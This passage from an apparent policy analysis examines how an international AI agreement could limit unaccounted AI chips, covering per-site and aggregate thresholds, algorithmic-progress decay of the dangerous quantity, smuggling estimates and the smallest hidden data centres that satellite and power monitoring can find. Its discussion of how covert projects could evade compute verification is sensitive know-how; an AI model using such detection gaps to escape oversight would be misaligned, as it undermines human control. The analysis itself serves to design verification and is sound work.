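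The lowest threshold leaves a gap, but it means the states do not have to track every small container. The total also does not require detailed accounts of the material. A similar rule applies to exports. Under a protocol published by the UK government (2018), Britain must report any export of more than 10 tonnes of such uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. It must also report smaller exports to the same state once they add up to more than 10 tonnes in a year, so splitting a shipment does not avoid the duty.

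### Buyers and countries under the AI Diffusion rule

The United States briefly adopted both kinds of limit for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restricted exports to most of the world. The exceptions were 18 close allies, which faced few limits, and countries such as China, which were already largely barred. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before exporters had to comply, so it shows how a government might write such limits but not whether they work.

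The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", which combines speed and numerical precision. An H100 scores about 15,800. A buyer could receive chips with a combined score of 26.9 million in a calendar year without the exporter needing a licence, and a country could receive 790 million under ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100e

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100e

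In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Heim gives the same two figures, 1,700 and roughly 50,000 H100s. The lower limit applied to each buyer's total purchases from all exporters, wherever the buyer put the chips. A buyer could not get more by ordering from another exporter or dividing the chips among several buildings. This is a better rule than a per-site limit when ownership is clear. But the allowance was annual, so a buyer could accumulate 5,100 H100e in three years.

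The country figure did not limit all the compute a country could hold, because companies that met security requirements could obtain a separate allowance that did not count towards it. For a company from outside the allied countries, this allowance started at about 40,000 H100e in each country and rose to 320,000 in 2027. A country with two such companies could therefore hold 690,000 H100e, almost 14 times the country figure. If small orders without a licence did not count either, ten buyers each ordering the maximum for three years would add another 51,000.

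The cap also stopped counting chips towards a country's allocation once they were lost, resold or scrapped. If 5,000 H100e disappeared, the country could import 5,000 more. That may be reasonable for a limit on how much compute a country can use, but an agreement that limits unaccounted compute has to count a missing chip until someone finds it or proves it was destroyed.

The agency set its larger allowances about a year behind the cluster sizes it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. It considered the small orders far too limited for such training. This resembles the reasoning behind a significant quantity. At usable speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost two years on 1,700 H100e and 23 days on 50,000. By that standard, a single buyer's yearly allowance was fairly safe, but the country's was not. To prevent misuse, the rule relied on licences, along with inspections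 and regular counts for the largest buyers.

All exporters shared the country's allocation, so one company's sales reduced what others could sell. The Bureau of Industry and Security set up a dashboard where exporters could check whether a country had reached its limit. An aggregate limit on undeclared chips would also require somebody to keep a running total.

*The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, objected that India and the Solomon Islands had the same allocation. That is a fair complaint about ordinary imports, but an equal limit makes more sense for unaccounted compute, because 11,600 H100e can complete the same run in either country. But shortfalls add up across countries. If 20 countries were each short 5,800 H100e, 116,000 would be missing worldwide, or ten significant quantities. Where chips cross borders easily, neighbouring countries could share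 one limit, as the European states do for their uranium.

### A combined rule

A slowdown that bans runs above 10^26 FLOP could use both limits. Suppose a country has 2 million H100e, and the parties set the aggregate limit at 5,800, half the significant quantity. They adopt MIRI's limit of 16 H100e for each site. From sellers' records, inspectors estimate that there are 1,200 undeclared sites with an average of 3 H100e each:

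1,200 × 3 = 3,600 H100e

This leaves 2,200 H100e for chips that are lost, stolen or missing from the records. If innocent mistakes had a standard deviation of 1,000 H100e and no consistent bias, they would exceed that allowance in about 1.4 per cent of counts, or about once in 18 years with four counts a year. But if inspectors had missed half the small sites, there would be 2,400 of them, and their combined 7,200 H100e would already exceed the aggregate limit. The estimate of the number of sites therefore matters at least as much as the limit on each one.

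The owners could also buy more chips without breaking the per-site limit. The next table shows the most that a given number of sites could hold.

| Per-site limit | Undeclared sites | Most they could hold | Share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 10,000 | 160,000 H100e | 1,380% |
| 16 H100e | 1,200 | 19,200 H100e | 166% |
| 8 H100e | 1,200 | 9,600 H100e | 83% |
| 4 H100e | 1,200 | 4,800 H100e | 41% |
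| 16 H100e | 360 | 5,760 H100e | 50% |

The parties would have to lower the per-site limit to 4 H100e for it to guarantee the aggregate limit on its own. Everyone with a standard server of eight H100s would then have to accept monitoring. Keeping the per-site limit at 16 H100e would guarantee the aggregate limit only if the country had no more than about 360 small sites, and even then there would be almost no room under the aggregate limit for missing chips.

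A middle category like the one for uranium would be less intrusive. Owners with more than 16 H100e would declare them and accept monitoring. Owners with 2 to 16 would only tell a national register how many they had and where. The government would be responsible for the sum of the registered chips and any unexplained shortfall. If that total rose to 7,000 H100e, the government would have to bring at least 1,200 under monitoring, starting with the largest of these small sites. At eight H100e each, that would be 150 sites. Nobody would have to accuse the owners of anything. Inspectors could check whether a sample of buyers had registered.

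The aggregate limit should count every chip in full, even though scattered chips train less efficiently. At the rate Epoch AI found, 1,200 sites would need about four times as much compute as one site to do the same training, which would seem to justify a limit of 23,200 H100e instead of 5,800. But the loss lasts only while the chips stay apart, and nobody monitors where undeclared chips are. The loss also does not apply to running agents, and better methods could reduce it.

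A halt with MIRI's limits would need a much stricter rule for small sites, because eight sites at the limit of 16 H100e would together exceed the significant quantity of 116 H100e. A government would have to register and monitor nearly every AI server on its territory to keep the country's total below that quantity.

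## How better algorithms shrink the figure

A fixed limit on missing chips becomes looser each year, because better algorithms let the same hidden chips produce a more capable model. A fixed FLOP limit on training runs can obscure this, because a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days will always take about 11,600 H100e. But that run will probably produce a better model in 2029 than in 2026. If the parties want to prevent a particular capability, they have to lower both the FLOP limit and the limit on missing chips as algorithms improve.

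### The decay rule

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute yields. Researchers usually describe its growth with g, the factor by which the FLOP needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year. If g is 3, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train two years ago takes 10^24 today. The name is slightly misleading, because most estimates also include the benefit of better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the estimates, uses the term "software progress" instead.

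The number of chips a cheat needs is proportional to the number of FLOP, so the significant quantity falls at the same rate:

significant quantity after t years = starting value ÷ g^t

A tolerance set as a fixed share of the significant quantity follows the same rule. The next table starts from 16,000 H100e, which could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a year.

| g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to halve |
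|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,330 H100e | 1,780 H100e | 590 H100e | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 2,670 H100e | 444 H100e | 74 H100e | 4.6 months |
| 16 | 1,000 H100e | 63 H100e | 4 H100e | 3 months |
| 60 | 267 H100e | 4 H100e | 0.07 H100e | 2 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, inspectors in a country with 2 million H100e would have to account for all but one in every 3,400 of them after three years. Errors in g also compound over time. If g is 6 rather than 3, the figure is half as large after one year and one-eighth as large after three.

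### Where the estimates come from

One of the first estimates was for image recognition. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular models in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. It had halved about every 16 months, which corresponds to a g of about 1.7. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) showed that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold depending on the performance target. An old model may need only a little more compute to reach an easy target but an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so later methods appear to save much more compute when the target is hard.

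For language models, the most cited figure is a factor of 3 per year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates how well a model predicts text to its number of weights and its amount of training data. They then let each weight and each piece of data count for more each year, and looked for the growth rates that best fitted models from 2012 to 2023. The result covers only initial training and omits gains from post-training. The method also assumes that all developers had equally good techniques at any given time. Epoch AI reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

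Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. To find out what compute alone contributes, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama, each consisting of four models that Meta trained by the same method with different amounts of compute. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points to the score. Among leading models, scores had also risen by 0.297 points a year that extra compute could not explain. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed:

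e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times as much

The first step is the weak point because it relies on only 12 models. Llama 2 alone gives a g of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. After three years, 16,000 H100e would shrink to 250 at the first rate and to 2 at the second. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range for g is 1 to 50, and at a g of 1 the figure would never fall.

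MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given test score falls. For each of a series of scores, it takes the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

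Some of these lines pass through very few models, and their slopes range from 2 to 30,000 a year. As an example of how such numbers arise, Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, which would be a 244-million-fold improvement if that pace continued for a year. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used a lot of compute relative to their ability, were inflating MIRI's result. Without them, the average dropped from about 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

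The lines that cover a longer period are more believable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes one for a score just below GPT-4's, which no earlier model in the data had reached. The compute needed for that score fell about ninefold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or roughly 150-fold in all. A run of GPT-4's size takes 2,700 H100e for 90 days, so by this measure about 18 H100e could have produced a comparable model in the same time by July 2025.

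The people who made these estimates are not very confident in them. MIRI's author personally expects about 20 for catching up, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's reviewer guesses 10, with a range of 2 to 50, and warns that his guess might change from day to day.

### Which rate fits a covert project

The estimates of 3 and 6 are mainly attempts to measure how better methods advance the field. MIRI's range measures how quickly other developers can reproduce a capability once someone has reached it. A covert project would often be trying to reproduce an existing capability.

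Catching up is easier than going first, partly because the later developer can train on the first model's output. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. The estimate of 6 leaves out models known to be distilled. MIRI includes them and does not count the compute used to train the teacher. That is the right way to count for an inspectorate, because a cheat can use an open model as the teacher without having to train it. MIRI also selects the most efficient models instead of typical ones, which makes sense if the cheat is competent.

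Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. At that pace, the compute needed to match a given model would fall about 40-fold a year.

Part of the gain comes from what the estimates leave out. The newer Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run, though it took less to train. A cheat who wanted to run thousands of copies would need extra chips. Developers may also have tuned recent models to the tests, and the compute estimates mostly exclude post-training. These are good reasons to doubt the rate of 60, but they don't bring it back down to 3. The commenter who had questioned MIRI's outliers still predicted that the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

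The catch-up rate fits less well when the parties fear a capability that nobody has reached, because a cheat then has no finished model to imitate and must work out how to build one alone. A cheat would face this problem under a halt that began before anyone had trained a dangerous model. Under a slowdown, declared developers would keep producing better models for a covert project to copy. A planner might therefore assume a g of 3 to 6 for a halt and 10 to 20 for a slowdown, though the evidence is too poor to exclude values well outside either range.

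If the parties are worried about hidden agents, they need the rate of algorithmic progress for inference instead. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms make models of a given quality about three times cheaper to run each year. At that rate, the compute needed to run 30,000 agents would fall from 1,500 H100e to about 56 in three years.

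### How much depends on scale

Some of the measured progress may come from larger training runs rather than new ideas. Epoch AI describes experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it largely replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If developers had adopted the transformer and then invented nothing else, researchers would still have recorded better efficiency every year because the runs were growing.

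Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 10^23 FLOP and found a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from all the changes they studied. Most of it came from the transformer and from a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against training data, and the other changes added little.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum post whose author disclaims any expertise, draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that, apart from the well-tuned transformer, improvements to the learning algorithm itself have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. With a g of 1.3, the figure of 16,000 H100e would fall only to about 7,300 after three years.

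That figure leaves out better data, which the post counts separately. The post's main example is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The author guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the chips more efficiently and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP required. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40 in seven years, or a g of about 1.7.

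However, GPT-2 is a very easy target, which makes progress look slow. Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10^18 FLOP in their experiments, so they had to extrapolate by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

If scale matters this much, the decay rule is too pessimistic about small covert projects, because methods that help most in huge runs help less with a few hundred chips. The figure would then fall more slowly as it got smaller.

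### Where the rule stops being credible

After three years at a g of 60, the rule gives 0.07 H100e. In a year, that much hardware performs about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That is enough to train a model with 1 billion weights on about 390 billion tokens. A model that small could hold little of the information stored in Grok 4, so it is hard to believe that it could match Grok 4.

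The data do not justify projecting so far ahead. The longest lines in MIRI's analysis cover less than two and a half years, and the steepest covers about seven months. The first model to reach a new level is often wasteful, so the compute needed to match it can drop sharply at first and then fall more slowly. Some savings are also limited. For example, a developer who runs chips at 50 per cent utilisation can at most double that rate.

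Nobody knows how far better algorithms could lower the figure, though. Scher and colleagues observe that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning, the basis of today's models, might need much less computing power. A single discovery can match years of ordinary progress. They equate the transformer's 7.2-fold saving with about two years of progress, and say the next such discovery could come with little warning.

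The rule is therefore useful for setting a figure one or perhaps two years ahead. Beyond that, the parties would need new measurements.

### Faster chips

Faster chips reduce the number of physical chips that make up the significant quantity, but not the quantity itself, because H100e already accounts for speed. If a new chip is four times as fast as an H100, 16,000 H100e is 4,000 chips. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, the significant quantity after three years would be 590 H100e, or 148 of those chips.

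A violation also becomes cheaper. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 16,000 of them cost $500 million. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys rises by 30 per cent a year. If that continued for three years, 590 H100e would cost about $8 million. Inspectors would then have to watch for violations by many medium-sized firms as well as by governments and large companies.

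As the dangerous quantity of compute falls, it fits in a smaller facility, which is harder to tell from an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100e already fit inside a 12-metre container, and faster chips will raise that number. They conclude that inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden facilities before they lose the ability to track new chips or supervise declared ones. Tracking and supervision deal with chips one at a time, so they still work when the dangerous quantity is small. Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient AI chips because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to conceal.

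The exception is a switch to 4-bit training, which would let each H100e do more work. The parties would then have to lower the figure even if the algorithms needed as many FLOP as before.

### Starting with a margin

The simplest response is to begin below the level that seems dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose their training limit of 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. How long a margin lasts depends on g:

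years of protection = ln(margin) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose models become dangerous once they are trained with as much compute as Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A limit of 10^24 FLOP then leaves a 500-fold margin, which would last 5.7 years if g is 3, 3.5 years if it is 6, 2.2 years if it is 16 and 1.5 years if it is 60.

A margin cannot protect a halt that lasts for decades. If g is 3, the limit must be three times lower for each extra year the halt lasts. A 20-year halt would need a starting margin of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, so the parties would have to ban training runs that one H100 could finish in under three minutes.

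Large margins also prohibit harmless work long before better algorithms make it dangerous, and the smaller tolerance causes more false alarms from the first day. A margin makes more sense as protection until the parties can next revise the figure.

### Revising the figure

The size of that margin depends on how often the parties revise the figure. If g is 6 and they revise it once a year, 16,000 H100e in January falls to 2,670 by December, so they must enforce 2,670 from the start to be safe all year. With quarterly revisions, they could start at about 10,200.

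Revising the figure sensibly would require measuring algorithmic progress under the agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers a way to do this. Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit the code and data in advance, and the agreement's technical body can obtain the finished model and test it. Comparing these models from year to year would show how much capability a given number of FLOP now yields. But the developers could use only approved methods, so the comparison would miss anything a covert project had discovered.

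In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. This power would be useful mainly after a sudden discovery. Another saving as large as the transformer's would cut a figure of 16,000 H100e to about 2,200 at once, whereas gradual progress at a g of 3 would lower it by only 9 per cent in 30 days.

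The time limit is a problem because the old figure would return after 30 days if either government objected, even though the new method still existed. A veto would always favour the looser limit, which governments may prefer for the same reasons that kept the IAEA's plutonium figure at 8 kg. Everyone would also learn from an emergency cut that someone had found a much more efficient method, which might encourage others to look for it.

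The parties could instead let the figure fall automatically every quarter unless they agreed to stop it. But they would have to choose a rate in advance, and a bad guess would soon put the figure far off. If the schedule assumed a g of 16 and the true value was 3, after two years inspectors would be looking for 63 missing H100e when the significant quantity was still 1,780. They would raise many alarms over shortfalls too small to produce the feared model.

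Lowering the tolerance does not help find missing chips, so it can put a country under suspicion for an old discrepancy. Suppose a country has had an unexplained shortfall of 2,000 H100e since the agreement began. It would be in good standing under a tolerance of 8,000 but become a suspect when the tolerance fell to 1,300, even if it had lost no more chips. Each reduction would have to come with better accounting, or with time for countries to resolve old discrepancies.

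### Slowing the decline

Margins and revisions adapt to better algorithms, whereas restrictions on research are meant to reduce g itself, which has a much larger effect over a long period. If the figure starts at 16,000 H100e, a g of 3 would reduce it to less than a third of one H100e after ten years. It would fall to 277 with a g of 1.5, the rate Rahman assumed for MIRI's agreement, and to about 2,600 with a g of 1.2.

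Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They point to a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produced it. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

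Data are a bigger problem for this approach than algorithms. If better data account for most of the progress, as Epoch AI thinks possible, a ban on new training algorithms would not stop most of it. The draft's definition of frontier methods includes selecting and generating data, but much of this work looks like ordinary business. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. An inspector would have trouble telling whether a firm that paid doctors to write sample answers was building a medical tool or improving a general-purpose model. Anyone with an open model can also generate training data privately.

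Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a research ban would slow the fall in the compute needed. Limits on compute should slow it somewhat even without a ban, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past innovations would never have happened if computing had not become cheaper, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind them. A cap on training would also end any gains that come only from making runs larger.

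Progress would probably continue, however. Researchers could still test ideas that need only a single server, like many in Barnett's catalogue, and combine or refine methods that are already public. AI agents might do some of this work. Epoch AI's reviewer doubts that automated research would cause explosive progress, partly because it would run short of compute. He still gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year if AI takes over the research. An improvement that large would reduce 16,000 H100e to less than one.

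Under a slowdown, developers would keep running large experiments, so the parties would have little reason to expect a lower g than in the past. Under a halt, Rahman's value of 1.5 is plausible, but nobody has observed AI research under such restrictions. Until the parties had measured progress for a year or two, they would be safer assuming that the figure was still falling at least threefold a year.

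## Whether chips can be accounted for closely enough

An agreement that bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP needs inspectors who would notice 11,600 missing H100e. To rule out a secret run of Grok 4's size within a year, inspectors would have to notice about 16,000 missing H100e. The best public estimates of how many chips exist and who has them are uncertain by a million H100e or more. Governments could make more accurate estimates than outside researchers, but nobody has shown how much more accurate.

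### How many chips there are and who owns them

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data, which run to the end of 2025. They report a world stock of 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That last figure is their judgement, and they give no calculation for it.

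These numbers are in H100 equivalents (H100e), although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies the same total of 20 million. The difference between H100e and physical chips matters to an inspector looking for hardware, because a missing million H100e could be 400,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or more than 3 million of its older A100s.

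Epoch AI estimates the number of these chips rather than counting them individually. It calculates Nvidia's sales by dividing the company's revenue from AI computing by an estimated price per chip, then allocates the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. For 2025, it raised Amazon's share of Nvidia's sales by one percentage point and lowered Google's by the same amount, based on the most recent analyst estimate. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's stock, so one percent of them is more than 100,000 H100e.

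It is also much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent of the stock, or about 3 million H100e, in specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources such as satellite images and building permits, so the rest isn't necessarily hidden. It estimates that five American companies own 71 per cent of the stock, so the parties to an agreement could locate most of it by asking those companies for addresses.

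Koopmanschap and Barten treat the missing million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is weak because a state could also take chips from a company that bought them openly, and Epoch AI's data would still list the company as their owner.

### Chips smuggled to China

Smuggled chips are the best-studied part of the gap. Epoch AI combined two calculations to reach a median estimate that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

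The first calculation starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second calculation starts with the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves, which gives about 700,000.

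Two cases make up nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. They explicitly allege that $510 million of it reached China, and other passages of the indictment suggest that the true amount was at least half of the $2.5 billion. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100e, almost ten times the 11,600 H100e that might need to be detected under an agreement. Epoch AI thinks anywhere from none to all of the missing chips could have gone to China.

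The result depends even more on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes that this share is between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, partly because investigators detect similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any reduction for false allegations, 282,000 detected H100e would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80 per cent had been detected, or 2.8 million if only 10 per cent had.

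The black-market calculation is only a partial check on this. It relies on journalists who spoke to a few dozen sellers at most, and much of its method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. Adding CNAS's estimate for 2024 to ChinaTalk's for 2025 gives 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk also built on CNAS's figure, so the three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions.

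Many of the smuggled chips are probably also part of Koopmanschap and Barten's missing million. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million H100e to China, which matches the share that Epoch AI published earlier in April, before it added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April (Epoch AI, 2026). The smuggled chips would then be among the 3.36 million with other owners, and adding the two estimates together would count many of them twice.

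### The accuracy required

The next table compares some of the significant quantities derived so far with a world stock of 20 million H100e.

| What the parties want to rule out | Significant quantity | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| A run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days | 116 H100e | 0.0006% |
| Post-training with 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | 1,160 H100e | 0.006% |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 11,600 H100e | 0.06% |
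| A run of Grok 4's size in a year | 16,000 H100e | 0.08% |

Even the largest of these is far smaller than the known errors and gaps in the public data.

| Error or gap | Size | Multiple of 16,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's chips counted twice until April 2026 | about 1 million H100e | 63 |
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips: Epoch AI's estimate compared with Nvidia's own figure | about 1.15 million H100e | 72 |
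| Width of the 90 per cent range for smuggled chips | 1.3 million H100e | 82 |
| Width of the 90 per cent range for Google's own chips | 1.4 million H100e | 88 |
| Chips sold but not yet running at the end of 2025 | about 4 million H100e | 250 |

The estimate in the Blackwell row is one of the few that outsiders could check against the manufacturer's count. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the difference is 1.15 million H100e, although it would be smaller if many of the chips were slower versions. For the previous generation, the model gave 4.3 million chips and Nvidia said 4 million. These are good results for a model built from financial reports, but an inspectorate would need much more precise estimates.

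The last row shows that some chips would be hard to account for even if every estimate were perfect. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, so around 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025. The other roughly 4 million were in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished buildings. Inspectors who visited only working data centres would not find them, and anyone hiding chips could claim for months that theirs were also awaiting installation.

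Nuclear inspectors can reliably detect a loss only if it is at least 3.29 times the standard error. By that rule, reliably detecting a loss of 16,000 H100e would require a standard error of no more than about 4,900 H100e, or 0.024 per cent of the world's stock. The Rokkasho plant would need about the same precision for its plutonium.

Each country would have its own count, so the counts would not need to be as precise in percentage terms. If China has 1.12 million H100e from legal sources and 660,000 from smugglers, 16,000 H100e is about 0.9 per cent of its total. But estimates of smuggling vary so widely that the total could be anywhere from 1.4 million to 2.7 million.

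Inspectors could use production and sales records instead of financial reports. Nvidia knows how many chips it has made, and Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, server companies and distributors. These records could remove most of the uncertainty about how many chips exist, but they would show less about where the chips went after the first sale. In the Megaspeed case, the location of 50,000 chips was still in dispute even though Nvidia had both the import figures and a count of the equipment on site.

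### How small a site inspectors can find

If records cannot account for every chip, inspectors have to look for the buildings that house them. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that detects data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every test site with a power capacity above 10 megawatts (MW), enough to run roughly 10,000 H100e. It missed all four smaller sites, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

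Four sites are very few, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not state how many larger ones the program found. If there were 20 and it found them all, it could still miss up to 14 per cent of such sites. If there were 100, it could miss at most about 3 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100e rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that public researchers can find sites of that size, but not that smaller sites would escape detection by an intelligence agency.

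Detection should get harder at about this size because smaller sites can use more common cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e gives off 10 MW of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but it could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower would stand out on a building that small, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 needs only packaged air conditioners, which 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

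Electricity records have the same limitation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW, and that 10,000 to 30,000 have more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100e. Monitoring every data centre above 10 MW is manageable, since the IAEA monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, but there are too many above 0.1 MW. That larger count also leaves out the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity as a small data centre.

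This assumes that nobody is hiding the site. A state could put chips in an existing factory, generate its own power and keep the training network off the internet. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment might reveal an underground site, but inspectors have to place them nearby, so the sensors are more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A site at the top of that range could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days.

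### Setting the tolerance at what inspectors can detect

An agreement could tolerate any shortfall too small for inspectors to detect reliably. Honest countries would then face few false accusations, and governments would not have to pretend they could enforce a stricter rule. The 1963 nuclear test ban similarly left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect.

The evidence suggests that an agreement would at first have to tolerate hundreds of thousands of unaccounted-for H100e in a country, and perhaps a million if the country has a large black market. A million is twice what a secret project has in one branch of the Plan A scenario. In 100 days, a million H100e could perform 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 17 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the parties banned only what they could detect, they would have to allow secret runs larger than any run known today.

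The test ban was still worth having because the United States and the Soviet Union stopped the atmospheric explosions that had spread fallout, even though they could still test underground. A compute agreement with a similar gap would achieve less. If the parties fear a single dangerous model, one hidden training run can produce it even if the agreement prevents others.

Setting the tolerance at the detection limit would also hide the problem if the parties came to treat that limit as a safe amount. They could avoid this by publishing two numbers. The significant quantity would stay at 11,600 H100e, for example, and the inspectorate would report each year how large a shortfall it could reliably detect. Governments could then see how much risk they were accepting and decide whether to pay for better accounting. They may not welcome this openness. The IAEA's annual report, for instance, no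 longer shows whether the agency meets its own detection goals.

### Lowering the tolerance in stages

The parties could instead begin with a loose tolerance and tighten it as inspectors learn where the chips are. Scher and colleagues set out a schedule for finding clusters, starting with the largest. The deadline for each size range falls just before the smallest cluster in that range, running at usable speed, could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP.

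| Size of cluster | Deadline for registering it | Time the smallest such cluster needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 to 100 H100e | Year 2 | 731 days |

The largest clusters in each row have far more time than they need. A cluster of 9,000 H100e could finish the run in 31 hours, so it could do seven runs before its deadline on day 10. Several smaller clusters could also share a run. The schedule is therefore better for planning inspectors' time than for guaranteeing that nobody finishes a forbidden run.

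An agreement would locate most of the world's compute quickly, because a small number of large sites hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues expect to verify the largest sites with satellites, electricity records and inspections, and to find smaller ones through sales records and interviews with the people who build and maintain data centres. They would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e into larger monitored facilities. The draft treaty gives countries only 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100e, but the schedule allows much longer for the smallest ones.

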